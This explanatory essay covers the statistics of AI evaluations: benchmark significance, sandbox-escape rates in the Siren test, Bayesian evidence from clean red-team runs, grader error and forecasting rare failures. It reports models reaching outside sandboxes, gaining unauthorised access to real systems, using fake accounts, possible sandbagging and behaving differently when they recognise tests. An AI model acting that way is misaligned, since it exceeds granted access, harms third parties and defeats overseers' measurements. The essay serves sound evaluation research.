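The public leaderboard already had this problem with weaker agents. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined its entries from 2023 to 2025, where the top two had each solved 396 tasks. It compared each pair of adjacent entries in the top 30, counting only the tasks that one agent solved and the other did not. None of the 29 comparisons was significant. There were typically 61 such tasks per pair, and with that many, one agent has to lead by about 17 tasks, or 3.4 points, for a significant result. On a larger version of the benchmark,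 with 2,294 tasks and more widely spread scores, 14 of 23 comparisons were significant.

More runs would not fix the benchmark's other faults. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that some of the benchmark's tests are flawed and that benchmark material has leaked into models' training data. If a model has memorised a solution, repeating the task only gives a more precise measure of its recall of that solution.

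Harder benchmarks still show large differences between current models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven of them on 100 tasks chosen to be difficult for such models, with five runs per task and partial credit for incomplete work. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 46.5%. No model earned full credit in all five runs on 80 of the 100 tasks, so even the best model's pass^5 for full credit was at most 20%.

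## Language-model safety tests: what low and zero counts prove

Developers train language models to avoid unsafe behaviour, so safety tests often produce counts close to zero. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested how it behaves in a faulty sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Claude Mythos 5.

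These figures appear to come from Siren, a test that O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) describe in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. In each scenario, an agent gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* that the test has 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. A hardened outer sandbox keeps the agent away from real systems.

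If each model ran 1,700 scenarios, Mythos 5.2 used outside resources in about 53 and Opus 5.5 in about 56. The standard error of the difference between their rates is 0.6 percentage points, three times the difference itself. With the sample-size formula for comparing two proportions, detecting a true difference of this size with 80% power would take

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(0.031 \times 0.969 + 0.033 \times 0.967)}{0.002^2} \approx 120{,}000$$

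independent scenarios per model. Running both models on the same scenarios and comparing them pair by pair would help. But even if the models disagreed on only 1% of scenarios, the comparison would take almost 20,000.

A small test can detect the gap between 3.1% and 39%. The same formula gives 16 scenarios per model. That is too few for its normal approximation to be reliable, but about two dozen per model are enough even with Fisher's exact test. Chance therefore can't explain the improvement since Mythos 5.

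The choice of scenarios might partly explain a model's lower failure rate. Anthropic raises this problem on its Alignment Science Blog, for a different set of tests in which researchers searched for scenarios that make models fail. Such scenarios often contain details that suit the models the researchers were working with, so another model may have a lower rate only because nobody looked for its weaknesses. The same caution applies to Siren if its designers refined the scenarios on older models.

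The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. 杨 lists three rules: the agent reaches or tries to reach outside the sandbox, it uses what it finds there, or it uses what it finds without reasonable grounds to think it has permission. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of unauthorised use was 0.6% to 1.6%. For Mythos 5, that rate was 25.8%. The 3.1% and 39% seem to follow the second rule. A gap between one model's 3.1% and another's 25% could easily be due to different rules rather than different behaviour.

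Anthropic also tested three protections together: clear instructions about the sandbox's limits, a tool for reporting flaws, and an automatic check of commands before they run. With all three on, unauthorised use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. In 1,700 scenarios, 0.1% is about two cases, and by the rule of three, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.18%. The difference is therefore not evidence that Mythos 5 is still worse than the other models under these protections.

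### How far a clean test should move belief

The rule of three gives an upper limit after a clean test, but a developer may also want to know how much the result should reduce concern about a model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for tests that try to elicit harmful output. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and such companies have a commercial interest in how customers view these tests. However, the argument rests on short calculations that readers can check.

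Suppose a model's harm rate is either $p_u$, which is too high, or $p_s$, which is acceptable. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds that the rate is too high by the likelihood ratio, which for $n$ independent prompts without harm is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n .$$

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. To push the ratio down to a chosen value $\tau$, an evaluator needs

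$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\big[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\big]} \approx \frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u-p_s}$$

clean prompts.

Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a public benchmark with 520 harmful requests, and sets the acceptable harm rate at half the excessive one. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean test gives a ratio of 0.073, so someone who began with even odds would put the probability of the higher rate at about 7%. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%. Reducing the odds of the higher rate tenfold requires 458 clean prompts in the first case and 4,602 in the second.

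The same calculation works when the test does find harm. Each harmful output roughly doubles the ratio, because it is twice as likely at the higher rate:

| Harmful outputs in 520 prompts | Ratio for 1% against 0.5% | Ratio for 0.1% against 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 12 |

Kaur's main numbers are correct, but one conclusion is easy to misread. Kaur finds that, at a 1% rate, a clean test carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output and "outweighs" it. The table shows that both results are evidence of safety, because a model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts. A single harmful output is evidence of danger, and weaker evidence than a clean test, only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

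A model with the acceptable rate of 0.5% produces no harmful outputs on 520 prompts only 7% of the time, so even an acceptable model would rarely provide the strong evidence in the table's first row. An evaluator who wants to show that such a model's rate is below 1% should plan a longer test that allows some failures. With 2,000 prompts and a limit of 12 harmful outputs, the model would pass about 80% of the time, and a model with a rate of 1% would pass about 4% of the time.

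The target $\tau$ depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds that the model is dangerous are even before the test, a clean test has to reduce those odds a hundredfold. According to Kaur, this takes 915 prompts at a 1% rate and 9,204 at 0.1%.

A laboratory can get stronger evidence by running more prompts or by using a test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose a skilled team elicits harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. The team is then $0.1/0.9$, or 0.11, times as likely to fail on a dangerous model as on an acceptable one, so a single failed campaign is strong evidence. If the team instead succeeded with 85% of acceptable models, the ratio would be only 0.67. To use this argument, the laboratory has to measure the team's success rate on models known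 to be dangerous and on models known to be acceptable. It also has to count each campaign as one trial, even if the team sent a hundred prompts, because each prompt builds on the replies to earlier ones.

### Four milestones and ten failures at each

Some dangerous tasks have several stages, and an agent in use may get many attempts. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) divided such tasks into milestones and tested the agent from a prepared state at the start of each one. On one task with four milestones, two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone.

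In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how many attempts an agent with this record could have before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. They count each try at a single milestone as one attempt. At 97.5% confidence, the limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, and 10 if it keeps all its progress.

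Let $p_i$ be the chance of passing milestone $i$ in one attempt. The chance of 40 failures in the test is $\prod_i (1-p_i)^{10}$, and the calculation keeps every combination of $p_i$ that makes this at least 2.5%. If all four chances are equal, then

$$(1-p)^{40} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 8.8\% .$$

The product is also largest when the chances are equal, so the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is at most $0.088^4$, or about 1 in 16,600.

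If every failure returns the agent to the start, completing the task requires four successes in a row. With $B$ attempts, such a run can begin in at most $B-3$ places, so

$$P(\text{completion}) \le (B-3)\,p^4 .$$

This stays below 1% up to $B = 169$. Adding up the chances for each possible run counts some outcomes more than once, so a more exact computer calculation gives a higher limit of 185.

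If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes anywhere among the $B$ attempts. At $p = 8.8\%$, the chance of this is 0.8% with 10 attempts, 1.2% with 11 and over 99.9% with 169. The same 40 failures can therefore support a risk below 1% or be compatible with near-certain completion, depending on how much progress a failed attempt erases.

A test also has to be much larger if progress carries over between attempts. For a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that the smallest test needs about 1,200 failures if progress resets and 16 million if it does not.

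Testing milestones separately can set a much lower limit on the agent's chance of completing the whole task. Forty failed runs of the whole task would limit the chance of success per run to 8.8%, while 40 failures spread over the milestones would limit it to 0.006%. The lower limit assumes that in deployment, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing a milestone never exceeds its chance from the prepared state. The test does not check this assumption.

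A shared cause is enough to break this assumption. Suppose an agent finds the right approach in 5% of campaigns and then passes every milestone, but otherwise passes none. A test that starts fresh each time would measure a 5% chance of passing each milestone. For two milestones, multiplying gives 0.25%, but the agent completes both in 5% of campaigns. The assumption also fails if the agent learns from its failures, and the calculation requires that there is no other route to the goal. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that estimates from milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

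### Correlated prompts

The calculations so far treat each prompt as an independent trial. Many benchmarks instead contain families of prompts built from the same template, and a model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the others. If each family has $m$ prompts and the correlation between results within a family is $\rho$, the usual correction replaces $n$ with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} .$$

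With 520 prompts in families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of prompts is about 274. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean test would then reduce the odds by a factor of 4 instead of 14. Kaur notes that the formula is approximate and recommends a model in which the harm rate varies between families, which gives a factor of about 6 here.

Siren has about 65 scenarios for each kind of sandbox. If results from the same kind of sandbox had a correlation of 0.1, the 1,700 scenarios would give as much information as about 230 independent ones, and the standard error of the 3.1% would rise from 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points. The true correlation may be smaller or larger, and Anthropic could estimate it from its results.

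Sampling several responses to the same prompt causes a similar problem. Kaur describes a test in the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Four of 328 prompts (1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1%) led to at least one response that the grader judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. For deployment, the rate per response is the one that matters, because users receive individual responses. But the card does not say how many of the 1,640 responses, five per prompt, were harmful. The four prompts could account for 4 to 20 harmful responses, so the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

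A larger benchmark won't help if its prompts are unlike those the model will receive. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries come mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks.

### When the grader is wrong

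Large tests usually rely on another language model to read the transcripts and flag harmful ones. If a grader flags a share $s$ of harmful transcripts and a share $f$ of harmless ones, and the true harm rate is $h$, then the expected share of flagged transcripts is

$$sh + f(1-h) .$$

Suppose 0.1% of a model's transcripts are harmful, and the grader catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 transcripts, it flags 9 of the 10 harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones. The reported rate is 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and 92% of the flags are wrong. A model with no harmful transcripts would score 1.0% on the same test, so the two models would look almost equally safe.

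An evaluator who knows $s$ and $f$ can solve the formula for $h$, but at such low rates they need to know $f$ very precisely. Checking the grader on 1,000 harmless transcripts would measure a false-alarm rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, three times the harm rate. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 points would take about 250,000 transcripts. Having people read the 109 flagged transcripts and discard the false alarms is much less work.

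Reading the flagged transcripts doesn't reveal the harm that the grader missed, which matters most when the count is zero. If the grader catches only half of all harmful transcripts, the upper limit on the harm rate after a count of zero doubles from $3/n$ to $6/n$. Evaluators can estimate the share it catches by planting known harmful examples, although it may recognise these more easily than unexpected ones.

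Anthropic searched its own records in this way after Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. That scan left out some transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and a fourth incident was later found among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

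The wider search makes it much less likely that many similar incidents remain. It also found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a small number. If the incidents were independent, a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. The four are also alike, because they all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them is weak evidence that the search would find a different kind of incident.

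Anthropic reports that monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). To turn this zero into an upper limit on how often the model sandbags, we would need to know how many transcripts there were in which sandbagging could have occurred and what share of sandbagging the monitoring would catch. That share is especially hard to estimate because a model that sandbags well looks like a less capable model.

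### When the model recognises the test

A language model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider that it is being tested without acting on the thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. Anthropic found strong signs of this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

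The size of this effect determines what a low count means. If a model recognises a share $a$ of test scenarios, the measured harm rate is

$$h_{\text{test}} = a\,h_{\text{recognised}} + (1-a)\,h_{\text{unrecognised}} .$$

Suppose a model recognises 90% of scenarios as tests and never causes harm in those. A measured harm rate of 0.3% then means a rate of 3% in the other scenarios. Recognising tests also weakens the evidence from zero counts. If a model goes through 1,700 scenarios without causing harm but suspects a test in 96% of them, only 68 scenarios show how it behaves without suspicion, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 0.18% to 4.3%. These 68 are not a random sample, and they may also be the least tempting scenarios.

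Recognizing a test can also push the measured rate above the rate in ordinary use, because a model that thinks nothing around it is real may take less care. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

In 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise in AISI's security testing, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The 95% Wilson interval for this rate is 11% to 35%, for that exercise only. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training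 or from greater awareness of tests. More runs of the same tests would not settle the disagreement, because the counts would be equally low under either explanation.

Researchers could help separate them with an experiment that randomly assigns half of a set of scenarios to a more realistic version, with fewer signs of a test, and compares the harm rates. Detecting an increase from 3% to 6% with 80% power would take about 750 scenarios in each half, and Siren is easily large enough for that. They would also have to confirm that the realistic versions arouse less suspicion and are otherwise equally tempting.

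### Forecasting rare behaviour

A model can show no failures in a test of a thousand prompts and still fail occasionally among the billions it receives in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a small test. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question, instead of counting failures. When the behaviour is a specific piece of text, they can calculate this probability directly from the model's token probabilities, even if it is one in a million.

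Most prompts have tiny elicitation probabilities, and the forecast depends on the largest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. In the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts with an elicitation probability above $p$ decreases roughly linearly with $-\ln(-\ln p)$. They fit a line to the highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

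Suppose that 1 in 100 test prompts has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and 1 in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and on a straight line it shrinks by the same factor at each further step:

| Share of prompts | Elicitation probability above | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
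| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 6.5% | forecast |

If the evaluator had sampled one response to each of 1,000 prompts, the test would almost certainly have found no instance of the behaviour. But the elicitation probabilities suggest that the worst of a million prompts will produce it about once in 15 responses.

Such forecasts are sensitive to the few test prompts with the highest values. If the value for 1 in 1,000 prompts were 0.003% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for 1 in a million would drop from 6.5% to 1.2%. Jones and colleagues checked their method against larger samples and found that it could predict the emergence of several undesirable behaviours over up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. A developer with 1,000 test prompts can therefore cite this evidence only for forecasts up to about a million prompts.

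The forecast also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. If new users ask for things unlike any test prompt, the fitted line provides no information about those requests. Importance sampling, which Yang, Mittal and colleagues used on small language models, can't supply that information either, because it estimates the chance of a rare output from one fixed prompt.

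More recently, according to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, Davidov and colleagues (2026) calculate a lower limit on how many responses a model will give before its first unsafe one. Their method can use prompts that had produced no failure when sampling stopped, because if a prompt's first 500 responses are safe, its first failure must come later. The researchers also choose how to divide their sampling budget among the prompts. The method suits rare failures, since most prompts will still have produced none when the budget runs out.
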